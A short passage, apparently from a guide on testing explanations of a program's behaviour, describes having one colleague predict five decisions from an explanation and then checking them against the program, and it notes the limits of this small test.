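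A developer who can't recruit that many people can ask one colleague to predict five of the program's decisions from the explanation, then run the program to check them. Each wrong prediction helps show where the explanation is false, incomplete or easy to misread, but the test doesn't measure how much the explanation helps on average.
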